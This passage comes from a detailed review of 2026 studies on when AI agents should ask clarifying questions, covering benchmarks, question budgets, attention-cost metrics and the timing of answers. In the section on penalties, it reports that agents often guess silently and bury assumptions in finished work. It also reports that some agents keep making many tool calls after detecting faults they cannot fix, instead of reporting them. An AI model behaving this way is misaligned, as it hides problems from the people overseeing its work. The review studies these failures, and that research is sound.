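Only the two Sonnet models could tell incomplete issues from complete ones reasonably well, with accuracy of 89% for Sonnet 4 under the strong prompt and 84% for Sonnet 3.5 under the moderate one. Encouragement to ask mostly made Llama ask about everything, but it made DeepSeek ask less, which is hard to explain. The cases were also easy, because GPT-4o had stripped code and error messages from the incomplete issues to leave a short overview. A model could have spotted these issues by their style alone, and real requests with one detail missing would probably be harder. On the other hand, a model that explored the code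 first and asked in its fourth turn counted as not asking.

### Separating the question from the coding

Agents may fail to ask questions because they have trouble noticing what they don't know while working on a repair. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, March 2026) tests a pair of agents in which one writes the code and the other reviews its planned actions and asks for clarification when needed. On a version of the same software issues with details removed, the pair solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. Both setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent given the full issues solved 70.8%, so using two agents recovered 8.2 of the 9.6 percentage points that the single agent had lost.

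The pair also asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because a hard repair can come with complete instructions and a trivial one can depend on a detail that only the task giver knows. Showing that the agent avoided unnecessary questions requires checking the questions themselves.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested the reviewing-agent method in October on ClarifyCodeBench, which has 80 fully specified programming tasks and 419 underspecified ones, each with a list of the questions a good programmer should ask. Each agent could ask at most five questions per task. Averaged over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, models that only had the option of asking reached 41.6% precision and 19.3% recall. Adding the reviewing agent lowered precision to 33.0% and raised recall to 23.6%, so the combined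 score rose only from 25.3% to 27.3%. With GPT-5.5, the reviewer found a few more of the listed questions but cut precision from 59% to 34%. The reviewer may be more useful in a large codebase, but on these short programs it mostly moved the agents from asking too few questions towards asking the wrong ones.

### Penalties and silent guessing

Any penalty for asking may teach a model to stop asking, because in training a bad question scores lower than no question and a guess is sometimes right. That would leave the overseer worse off, since she can see a needless question but not an assumption buried in the finished work.

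Even without a penalty, though, models already guess silently. Under the neutral prompt in *Ambig-SWE*, five of the six models asked nothing on at least 44% of the incomplete issues. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in coding products that people use. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 asked 0.5 questions per run and solved 7% of tasks. When told that it must ask or it would fail, it asked 4.7 and solved 53%. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 12% under the same instructions. It responded more to a rule against filling gaps by inference from the codebase. Instructions like these can't do much harm on HiL-Bench, where every task needs questions, but on complete tasks they might produce an agent like Llama under strong encouragement.

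An agent may also stay silent about a problem it has detected. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on faults that they could not repair. In 98.6% of runs, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this, after about 7.5 steps on average, and then made another 39 tool calls. A tool for handing the problem to a human shortened the delay, but encouraging its use risked handoffs on faults that the agents could have fixed.

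Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward that added 0.3 for each question that found a blocker, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and at the end added the share of blockers found. In each domain they trained on 120 tasks and tested on 30 others. On SQL, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and pass@3 from 11% to 24%. On software, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and pass@3 from 1% to 7%, a gain of about two tasks. Both precision and recall improved, so the model did not learn to avoid asking questions.

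Whether an agent should ask depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With 3.8 blockers per task, each one found adds about 0.26 to the final reward, so a hit is worth 0.56 in total and a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of hitting. If a miss lost 0.5 instead, the chance would have to be above 47%. An agent whose questions hit 26% of the time, as Opus 4.6's did on software tasks, would then get more reward by never asking. To discourage silence, the team added a rule that an agent that finds no blockers gets no final reward, but the rule changes nothing because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case.

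*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) comes closer to confirming the worry that penalizing questions teaches a model to stop asking. Its models had to work out which thing a speaker meant, and each question reduced their reward. Before training, the model was right 78.2% of the time, no better than a method that never asked (79.2%), and its average reward was lower (0.486 against 0.584), so training could be expected to discourage questions. When trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model kept asking in every run, but in one run it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes, although some requests needed two or three.

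Penalties can vary with the request and the question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases the reward for asking on whether the request was ambiguous, so that staying silent doesn't score better on requests that need a question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, rewarded questions for seeking information that affects success and that the user could supply, and for not repeating known facts. Their small trained model asked 3.0 questions per software issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1, but the same coding agent solved 36.8% of issues with either model's questions. So a model can learn to ask less without its work getting worse. A proper test of the objection would train one model under several sizes of penalty and count its unstated assumptions, including on tasks where a guess is often right.

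### Deciding that a question was unnecessary

All of these penalties need a rule for deciding which questions are unnecessary. A question is unnecessary if the instructions contained the answer, the agent could have looked it up, or no plausible answer would have changed the result.

The easiest way to tell that a question is unnecessary is to check whether the instructions already answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 compares each question with the shortened issue and labels it redundant if the issue contains the answer. Fang and colleagues use a stricter test in CONTRA, their method for filtering an agent's candidate questions before the agent asks them. A model may mark a question as settled only if it can cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other. With GPT-5-mini, removing this check cut precision from 36.2% to 26.5%, a larger drop than from removing either of the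 other two filters.

Whether an agent could have found an answer itself depends on the agent. In *Ambig-SWE*, the agent could ask which files needed changing or search the code for them. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 46.6% of the issues when it asked for the locations and 43.8% when it didn't. DeepSeek-v2 solved 13.2% with the locations and 4.6% without. The models chose when to ask, so the difference isn't purely an effect of the answers. Still, the same question looks close to pointless for one model and very useful for the other. Counting it as unnecessary for both holds the weaker model to the stronger one's standard, which is reasonable if the task giver has little time for questions but harsh if she would happily name the file. HiL-Bench avoids the problem by rejecting any blocker whose answer the agent could find itself. Other experiments add an extra penalty for questions that the agent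 could have avoided.

CONTRA runs code to test whether the answer to a question would change the result. For each question, it takes two plausible answers and has the model write three programs for each. It then runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it, so that a bug in one program doesn't determine the result. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. This can miss real differences that the chosen inputs don't expose. Removing the test raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9% and lowered precision to 28.0%, so the test had been discarding some necessary questions. With all its filters in place, CONTRA averaged 45.4% precision and 38.0% recall over the four models, the best of the methods compared, but more than half of its questions still matched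 nothing on the benchmark's list.

The test has to use the answers the task giver might plausibly have given. Suppose the sales agent thinks calendar quarters are 70% likely, asks, and hears that the manager does want calendar quarters. The table is the same as it would have been without the question, but the question was still a good one because there was a 30% chance that guessing would ruin the table. A rule based only on the actual reply would penalize the agent for being right about its own uncertainty. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* values each reply by comparing a fixed model's predictions with and without that reply in the conversation. Because the comparison uses probabilities, a reply that only confirms the likelier reading can still earn credit.

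HiL-Bench treats every question that matches no registered blocker as irrelevant. Compared with human labels, the simulated user was right about 97% of the questions it accepted, but it accepted only 91% of those it should have. An agent can therefore lose points for a sensible question, either because the simulated user wrongly rejects it or because it concerns a gap that the annotators overlooked.

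A question can be necessary even if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* has a category for questions whose answers appear in neither the shortened nor the complete issue, such as asking a user about the internal state of a cache manager. The agent may well need this information, but the person who reported the fault almost certainly doesn't have it. The question wastes her time, and the agent should instead ask about something she has seen, like the error message. Scoring the question as unnecessary would push the agent to go ahead as if it already had the information.

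## Limits on the number of questions and the effort of answering them

A task giver can limit how many questions an agent may ask, for example to two, and the agent then has to choose which ones to ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues at Columbia University and Oracle tested such limits in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026). They ran eight models three times each on 382 tasks in which an agent serves a customer by changing shop orders, rebooking flights, fixing phone faults or buying products on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. GPT-5.5 played the customer. It opened with a bare request, such as "Find me milks & creams", and mentioned a diet, a package size or a price limit only if the agent asked.

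### What uses up the budget

The *question budget* is the largest number of questions the agent may ask in one task, here one, two or three. A question is any message that asks the customer for something optional, whether a clarification, a confirmation or a reaction to a suggestion. Exchanges required by company policy, such as checking the customer's identity or getting her consent before canceling a booking, don't count. If the agent adds an optional question to an identity check, the whole message counts. A classifier model sorts the messages. It agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (90%).

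The agent's instructions state the budget, and the agent does not have to use all of it. Once the budget is used up, the program holds back any further optional question and tells the agent to proceed with the information it has. If the agent keeps asking, it gets a stock refusal.

These budgets limit messages, so agents can ask more questions than the budget suggests by putting several in one message. With no limit, agents sent 2.84 optional messages per task, containing 5.39 separate questions. With a budget of one, they sent 0.84 messages containing 1.74 questions, and the share of messages that bundled several questions rose from 53% to 64%. The budgets also exempt some exchanges, which numbered between 3.4 and 3.7 per task, more than the optional ones.

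### Pricing the effort of an answer

A count treats all questions alike, so Zhang and colleagues also gave each message an *attention cost*:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

Here r is how easy the message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how much the question is worth asking, from 0 to 10. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives both scores. It gives a high v only if the question is necessary by the tests in the last section and the customer can answer it. The judge doesn't see the customer's reply, so an agent doesn't lose points when the answer only confirms its guess.

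Each message therefore counts as between 1 and 3 units. If the judge gives the sales agent's question about calendar or financial quarters 18 for readability and 9 for value, it counts as 1.2 units. If the agent asks which file holds the sales figures when it could have opened the folder, the question may be just as readable, but with a value of 1 it counts as 2.0 units.

Other cost models treat effort differently. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question and call modeling people's real mental load an open challenge. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns separate costs to interrupting the person and to the time they take to answer, so a question that the agent withdraws in time incurs only the interruption cost. It also includes a cost for delay, which the attention cost ignores, although a manager may mind a stalled report more than a question. *From Task Success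 to Productive Success* (2026) counts roughly how many words each side has to write and read, and acknowledges that this doesn't measure attention or frustration.

Zhang and colleagues checked their attention cost against people's impressions. Two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and picked the more tiring one in each, without seeing the costs or which agent was which. In the 60 pairs where both agents had asked the same number of questions, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost in 75% of their answers, leaving out ties. In the other 60 pairs, they picked the conversation with more questions only 62.5% of the time.

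Nearly all of the agreement came from the value score. Ranking the equal-count pairs by value alone matched the annotators 73.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for reading effort alone and 56.7% for the number of words in the questions, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But reading effort hardly varied within these pairs, so the test had little chance of detecting its effect.

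The 75% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The team used only equal-count pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit, and the conversations came from only two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4. Also, the annotators were reading transcripts rather than answering the questions in the middle of other work.

### What the limits saved and lost

Compared with unlimited asking, budgets of one, two and three questions cut the attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36%. They lowered the task reward, a score out of 100, by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points. According to the paper's abstract, the budgets kept 86% to 94% of the reward.

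That range makes the budgets look better than they are, because agents earn much of the reward without asking anything. The eight models averaged 35.4 points with no questions allowed and 49.4 with unlimited questions, so agents that never ask still earn 72% of the unlimited-question score. Asking adds 14.0 points, and agents under the budgets keep 49%, 71% and 80% of that gain, as Zhang and colleagues also report.

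Whether the saving justifies the loss depends on how much the user minds being asked. The team subtracts a price λ for each unit of attention cost from the reward:

U = R − λA,

where R is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and A is the total attention cost of the task. At λ = 0.03, each unit takes 3 points off a score out of 100. The table applies three prices to the published averages.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost, units | Reward | Net at 1 point per unit | Net at 3 points | Net at 10 points |
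|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| One | 1.19 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| Two | 2.13 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 39.0 | 24.1 |
| Three | 2.84 | 46.6 | 43.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Unlimited | 4.42 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 36.1 | 5.2 |

The *break-even λ* is the value at which two settings tie, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in effort. Going from three questions to unlimited asking gains 2.8 points for 1.58 more units of effort, or about 1.8 points per unit, so λ is 0.018. Going from one or two questions to unlimited asking, it is 0.022 and 0.018. Users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of effort are better off with a limit.

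Two points is a low value for a customer to put on her attention in many of these tasks. It means accepting roughly two more failures per hundred tasks to avoid one clear, useful question in each. A customer would probably rather answer a question than have a flight change fail, but she might not feel that way about buying milk.

The table also includes the option of forbidding questions, which the team's comparison of budgets omits. One question gains 6.9 points over none for 1.19 units, or 5.8 points per unit. A user who would give up more than 5.8 points to avoid one unit would, on these averages, be better off with an agent that never asks. The agents in the no-question runs were only refused permission to ask. A model prepared for working alone might do better, which would lower the 5.8 points per unit.

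The savings also depend on whether exempt exchanges are counted. If each one counts as one unit, the three budgets save 38%, 27% and 17% instead of 73%, 52% and 36%. These smaller figures are closer to what the customer would notice, because she has to answer an identity check whether or not the policy requires it.

### Models that ask well and models that ask often

The averages don't show the large differences between models. The last column divides each model's gain from unlimited asking by the attention needed to answer its questions.

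| Model | Reward, no questions | Reward, up to three | Reward, unlimited | Points gained per unit, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 43.6 | 46.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 26.6 | 29.1 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 48.9 | 1.6 |
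| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.7 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 0.8 |

Grok 4.6 ranks fifth when models may not ask questions and second when they may. One question is enough to move it to second, with about 54 points against 46 for GPT-5.4 in third. A benchmark that gives complete instructions or forbids questions can therefore miss much of what makes one model more useful than another.

The contrast is sharpest on the phone-fault tasks, called Telecom. With unlimited questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. GPT-4.1 is a much older model and solved only 24% of these tasks without asking, compared with Astra's 49%, so part of the gap is that Astra can act on what it learns. Astra's customers still had work to do, because its Telecom conversations also contained almost 12 exempt messages per task, such as asking the customer to try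 a setting on the phone.

A tight limit on questions hurts models more when they are better at asking. On Telecom, a limit of one question cut Astra's reward from 81 to 65 and GPT-4.1's from 29 to 25. Across all four kinds of task, at 3 points per unit, Astra did best with three questions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. Giving each model its own limit gained only 0.9 points over giving them all two questions, so a single limit is a reasonable default when the user doesn't know how well the model asks.

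Those best budgets again exclude the option of asking no questions. With that penalty for asking, the published results by domain imply that GPT-4.1 nets about 38 points if it never asks and 36 if it asks once, while Grok 4.3 nets about 42 and 41. It seems that both models should ask only when the task giver doesn't mind, if at all.

The judge may slightly bias comparisons between models, because it comes from OpenAI and rated messages from OpenAI's models as easier to read more often than the annotators did. Counting questions instead of measuring the attention required leaves the order of the two models unchanged in 237 of 252 pairwise comparisons.

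### Telling the agent to ask sparingly

Instead of setting a hard limit, a user could tell the agent that questions take up her time. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a notice that told the agent to check its tools and the conversation first and to ask only if it couldn't proceed otherwise. The attention cost fell by 16% and the reward by 2.4 points, so the reward gained per unit of attention cost stayed about the same.

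The notice produced the smallest percentage reductions in the models with the highest attention cost. Averaged over the four kinds of task, it cut GPT-6 Astra's attention cost by 30%, from an already low 2.95 units. It cut GPT-4.1's by 16%, to 5.6 units, and Grok 4.3's by 9%, to 7.1. A model that can't tell which questions are necessary probably can't follow an instruction to drop the unnecessary ones, but a cap works even if the model doesn't understand it. The busy-executive note in LHAW had a larger effect, cutting Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions by a third compared with no note.

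A fair comparison matches the notice with budgets that use the same number of units. With the notice, agents used 3.73 units and earned 47.0 points. No single budget uses exactly 3.73 units, but a user could reach that average by randomly allowing unlimited questions on 56% of tasks and three questions on the rest. This mix earns an average of 48.2 points, 1.2 more than the notice. Zhang's team mixes budgets separately for each model and domain and gets a difference of 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So the notice is no better than choosing randomly between two limits, and perhaps slightly worse.

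The team also adapted the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues. Like REVOIR, the adapted method simulates the user's replies to possible questions, but it asks the best question if that would raise the probability of the most likely reading by more than a threshold. This increased the attention cost by 4%, partly because the threshold was so low that 82% of the estimates cleared it. In a follow-up on three GPT models with the same budgets as the ordinary agents, the adapted method asked as many questions but earned 4.6 points less at equal cost.

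Among the questions it approved, the model's estimates had no correlation with the value the judge assigned. The rule for when asking is worthwhile assumes that the agent knows how likely its guess is to be right, and here the agent apparently didn't. The method also measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, not whether the outcome depends on that answer. These results apply to the adaptation, with its one main threshold, and the original method may do better in the setting its designers chose.

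### Questions the agent never asks

Like precision in HiL-Bench, the value score covers only the questions that the agent asked, so it has to be read alongside recall.

On WebShop, Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of a shopper's unstated requirements that came out in her replies. Each shopper had 7.1 such requirements on average. Even with unlimited questions, recall was only 31.1%, so the agents asked too little on this task.

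Recall also exposed a fault in the team's own method, *memory-guided review*. This method gives the agent a record of everything the user has said. Before a question is sent, the same model checks it against the record and approves it, rewrites it, or blocks it if the answer is already in the record or available through the tools. The method worked fairly well across all four kinds of task. Compared with a plain budget of the same size, it reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, lowered reward by 0.8 points and raised the judged value of the questions by 2.3 points out of 100. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. A version without the memory lowered both reward and value for the same demand on attention.

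On WebShop, however, recall fell from 28.3% with the plain budgets to 22.6% with the review. Part of the drop came from asking fewer questions, but recall was still 2.9 points lower with the review when the number of questions was the same. The reviewing model had counted options on the product page as the shopper's preferences. If the page listed waist sizes, the model treated the size question as answered and blocked it, although only the shopper knew her size.

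The team then required a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier reply that contained the answer. On three GPT models, recall rose from 27.9% to 33.2% and reward from 40.0 to 45.2, while the average value of the questions fell by 0.8 points. Someone looking only at question value would have rejected the change. But the stricter rule seemed to lower reward on retail tasks during development, and the team applied it only to WebShop.

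### Customers who volunteer more

In all these results, the simulated customer answers only what the agent asks. In a smaller study, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 on 60 tasks, the team restored the benchmarks' original instructions for the customer, which make her more forthcoming.

| GPT-6 Astra | Reward, reserved customer | Reward, forthcoming customer |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited questions | 78.3 | 88.3 |
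| One question | 58.3 | 85.8 |
| One question, with memory-guided review | 70.0 | 83.3 |

Limiting Astra to one question lowered its score by 20 points with the reserved customer and by 2.5 with the forthcoming one. Memory-guided review gained 11.7 points with the reserved customer but lost 2.5 with the forthcoming one. Without a limit, Astra's attention cost was 47% lower with the forthcoming customer, since it had less to ask about. Limiting GPT-4.1 to two questions lowered its score by 9 points with the reserved customer and not at all with the forthcoming one, while halving its attention cost.

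How much a limit hurts results depends heavily on the person answering, and nobody knows which of these two customers is closer to a real one. With only 20 tasks in each of three domains, the figures are rough, but a drop from 20 points to 2.5 is hard to explain by chance.

A simulated user that reveals information too readily can also train an agent to ask vague questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a small model for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more predictable. Their first simulated user revealed the next part of the goal in response to any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, and the model soon asked almost only vague questions. They replaced this user with a stricter one that answered such questions with "No, that's all."

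### Larger budgets and changes in the ranking

Average reward across Zhang and colleagues' eight models rose with each increase in the question budget. Individual models and other experiments don't always show this pattern, even though a model could leave the extra questions unused.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, made each model ask exactly one, two or three questions about 518 vague queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. A simulated user answered from the full query, or said "unknown" if the full query didn't contain the answer. Another model rewrote the vague query using the answers, and a search agent ran it. The score is the share of important facts from the agent's full-query search that it recovered. With no questions, the score was 19.4.

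| Model | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| ERNIE-4.5-Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first of the seven models tested when they may ask one or two questions. When they may ask three, it falls to sixth and ERNIE, Baidu's own model, ranks first. These models are from 2025 and have since been superseded, but the reversal shows that when an experiment tests only one question limit, the winner can depend on which limit the experimenter picks.

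The researchers suggest that larger question budgets reward models that keep choosing good questions, but their own figures make this doubtful. With three questions, GPT-5.2 got at least one usable answer in 81% of its runs and ERNIE-4.5-Turbo in only 61%, yet ERNIE scored higher. ERNIE also played the user, rewrote the queries and judged the results, so it may work better with questions in its own style. The researchers tried other judges, and GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of ERNIE with each of them, but they ran this check only with one question.

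These are also quotas, not limits, so a model with two good questions had to find a third. It often asked about location, which the full query didn't specify in at least 69% of cases. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw something similar in software tasks, where, as the number of questions grew, success leveled off and the share the user could answer fell.

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, a separate model could ask the user a question after each action by the agent, a small Qwen3 model working on retail and airline tasks. Success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with middling question budgets, then leveled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. A budget of two questions cut the agent's steps per task from 24.2 to 22.1 but didn't raise success. The best results came with a budget of around 16, far more than any in the customer-service study, and larger budgets made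 the conversations longer with no gain.

Deng's team attributes the decline to clutter, since each exchange stays in the agent's context and can distract it from the task. This is plausible for a small model, but a dip at the largest budgets could also be noise, because each of the 50 airline tasks accounts for two percentage points. Stronger models can also do worse. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), models question a simulated developer before writing a formal specification of a program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on basic tasks at both budgets tested, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on advanced tasks with a budget of ten.

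An experimenter can also build the budget into training. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write correct programs from damaged instructions while keeping its *average* number of questions under a limit. They counted each question separately, so the model could not lower its count by bundling several into one message. After each batch of tasks, the penalty per question rose by 0.1 times the amount by which the average exceeded the limit, or fell if the average was below it. With a limit of 0.5 and an average of 0.9, for example, the penalty rises by 0.04. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, which was the difficulty with the fixed penalties for coding agents.

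| Average questions allowed | Questions asked per task | Share of tests passed, two training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8%, 76.1% |
| 1.0 | about 0.86 | 76.4%, 77.8% |

Limits above one question per task brought no further gain, and limits of 0 and 0.25 left the model worse than before training. With a limit of 0.75, it asked fewer questions than the untrained model and passed more tests. Some of the improvement came from better programming, since models trained under limits too loose to matter also improved. The experiment used one small model on short programs, and two training runs with the same limit could differ by more than three points, about as much as the difference between some adjacent limits.

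## Supplying the answer at a fixed time, whether or not the model asks

Budgets and penalties change how often an agent asks, but they don't correct an agent that is told "financial quarters" and still groups the figures by calendar quarter. In a forced-answer run, the agent gets the answer at a fixed time whether or not it asks, so any remaining gap between this run and the full-specification run comes from how the agent uses the answer or how late it arrives. Varying the arrival time shows how much the delay matters.

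### Five arrival times

Gulati and colleagues, at the consulting firm PwC, published an experiment of this kind in May 2026. They ran each of 84 underspecified tasks from LHAW (36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro) under seven conditions. The agent got complete instructions, no answer, or the answer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the expected run. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs. All four models date from late 2025 and have successors.

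On a task that takes the model ten steps with complete instructions, the answer arrives at step 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% point nearly always falls right after the agent's first action. A few SWE-Bench Pro tasks took a single step, so all five arrival times are the same for them.

The answer comes as a user message that the team filled in from a template, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." One of the less helpful messages gave a date range and then added "Also, 0.50." An agent could reasonably ignore a bare 0.50, so some failures to use the answer are probably caused by the wording of the message.

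### Missing goals and missing inputs

The table gives pass@3 by what was missing: the goal (what to produce), the input (where the data are) or a constraint (a rule such as "top 5").

| Benchmark and missing piece | Complete instructions | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
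| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal right after their first action did almost as well as agents that had known it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone if the answer came 30% of the way through the run, and from 70% on it made no difference. In one task, the user asked for an export suitable for spreadsheet analysis and meant a CSV file, but without that detail the models produced JSON. When the answer came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the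 wrong format.

At the start of the run, asking about the goal would gain 0.38 before the penalty of 0.1 per question used in the sales example. Asking would break even 30% of the way through the run and lose points after that. Asking about an input gains only 0.13 even at the start, because an agent can often find the right database table by searching.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal has to arrive within the first tenth of the run, while an answer about an input keeps its value until about halfway. The claim about inputs is hard to see in their figures. On MCP-Atlas, the gain from an answer about the input falls from 0.13 at 10% of the run to 0.03 at 30%, about the same proportional loss as for goals (0.38 to 0.10). On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain from answers about inputs declines steadily, while answers about the goal still gain 0.25 at 90%. The safer conclusion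 is that early answers help more than late ones and that the rate of decline depends on the benchmark.

The abstract also makes the stronger claim that any answer after the midpoint does worse than no answer. The best support for it is the input row on MCP-Atlas, where an answer at 90% scored 0.25 and no answer scored 0.33. That row averages over 28 task-model pairs, so the difference is about two pairs and could easily be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer at 90% beat no answer for every kind of missing information.

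A late answer can still harm individual runs. In one TheAgentCompany task, the missing rule was that a budget report should give all figures in thousands. Agents that received the rule halfway through tried to rescale what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

### Why lateness matters

The team explains the decline with a simple bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

V(t) is the value of the answer when it arrives at time t, and C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing detail. Suppose the sales agent has taken ten steps when the manager mentions financial quarters. It took four steps to find and clean the sales file, which was necessary for either kind of quarter, and six to group the sales by calendar quarter. C is then 0.6, so the answer is worth at most 40% of its starting value.

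The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those six steps. This is true for an email it has sent but too pessimistic for a spreadsheet, which it can regroup in a step or two. Code is also easy to change, which may be why late answers kept much of their value on SWE-Bench Pro. The one-step tasks flatten that curve too, since a "late" answer isn't actually late for them.

The later the answer arrives, the more steps the agent takes that a fully informed agent would not have taken. On TheAgentCompany, these steps made up none of the work before the answer when it came at the 10% mark, and 21.7% when it came at the 90% mark. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits, because they count useful exploration as waste.

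### The uninformative constraint result

A forced answer can raise the score only if complete instructions would. For constraints on MCP-Atlas, agents scored 0.12 both with complete instructions and with no answer, so the flat scores for answers supplied in between can't show whether timing matters. The scores would be just as flat if late answers were as good as early ones or if answers about constraints never helped.

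The 0.12 is also oddly low. In LHAW's own runs, the three models that both experiments tested solved 87% to 100% of the complete MCP-Atlas tasks, so the tasks can't be that hard. Something in the new setup probably lowered the scores and may have affected the other rows too.

SWE-Bench Pro is more informative, because models scored 0.81 with complete instructions and 0.56 with incomplete ones. Supplying the missing constraint 10% of the way through the run recovered all of the difference, and supplying it at 90% recovered about half. TheAgentCompany has the same problem as MCP-Atlas. No model solved any of its constraint tasks under any condition, and even with complete instructions, models solved only 20% of the tasks whose incomplete version leaves out the goal.

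Some of the data handling is also doubtful. The team dropped pairs in which any needed run failed to complete, which left 74 of 144 on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro the rows add up to 88 pairs, although 18 tasks and three models make only 54, so some pairs must count more than once. The large early effect for goals on MCP-Atlas (14 of 18 pairs solved at 10%, nine at 30%) probably holds despite these problems, but differences of a few hundredths don't deserve much weight.

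Some early answers on SWE-Bench Pro led to higher scores than complete instructions did, most clearly for inputs (1.00 against 0.83). Gulati's team attributes this mostly to small samples, but also suggests that the model may pay more attention to a detail in a separate message than to the same words in a long task. If so, a forced answer gives the model the missing information and also hints that it matters.

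### When the models chose the moment

The team then turned the question tool back on and ran 100 sessions with each of three models on seven TheAgentCompany tasks. The ask rates, already compared with LHAW's, were 52% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The 52% that the abstract presents as over-asking is only the share of sessions in which the agent asked any question. Every task had information removed, and the prompt told the agents to use the tool to get missing details. Agents usually solve some of these tasks even without those details, so the ideal rate is below 100%, but it is hard to see why 52% would be too high. Better evidence of over-asking is that GPT-5.2 asked 89 questions in 52 sessions. The simulated user answered any question by supplying everything the team had removed, so the 37 follow-up questions could add little.

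Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Gulati and colleagues hypothesize that the quality of questions matters more than their number. Their design can't show this, because a vague question got the same reply as a precise one. Sonnet may just be better at these tasks.

GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the session on average, and Sonnet 50%. This is late by the standard of the MCP-Atlas goal tasks. But these sessions were on TheAgentCompany, where runs that were given an answer about the goal at a fixed time scored between 0.08 and 0.12 at all five times, compared with 0.12 for runs given no answer. It therefore isn't clear that asking earlier would have helped.

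### The same information over several messages

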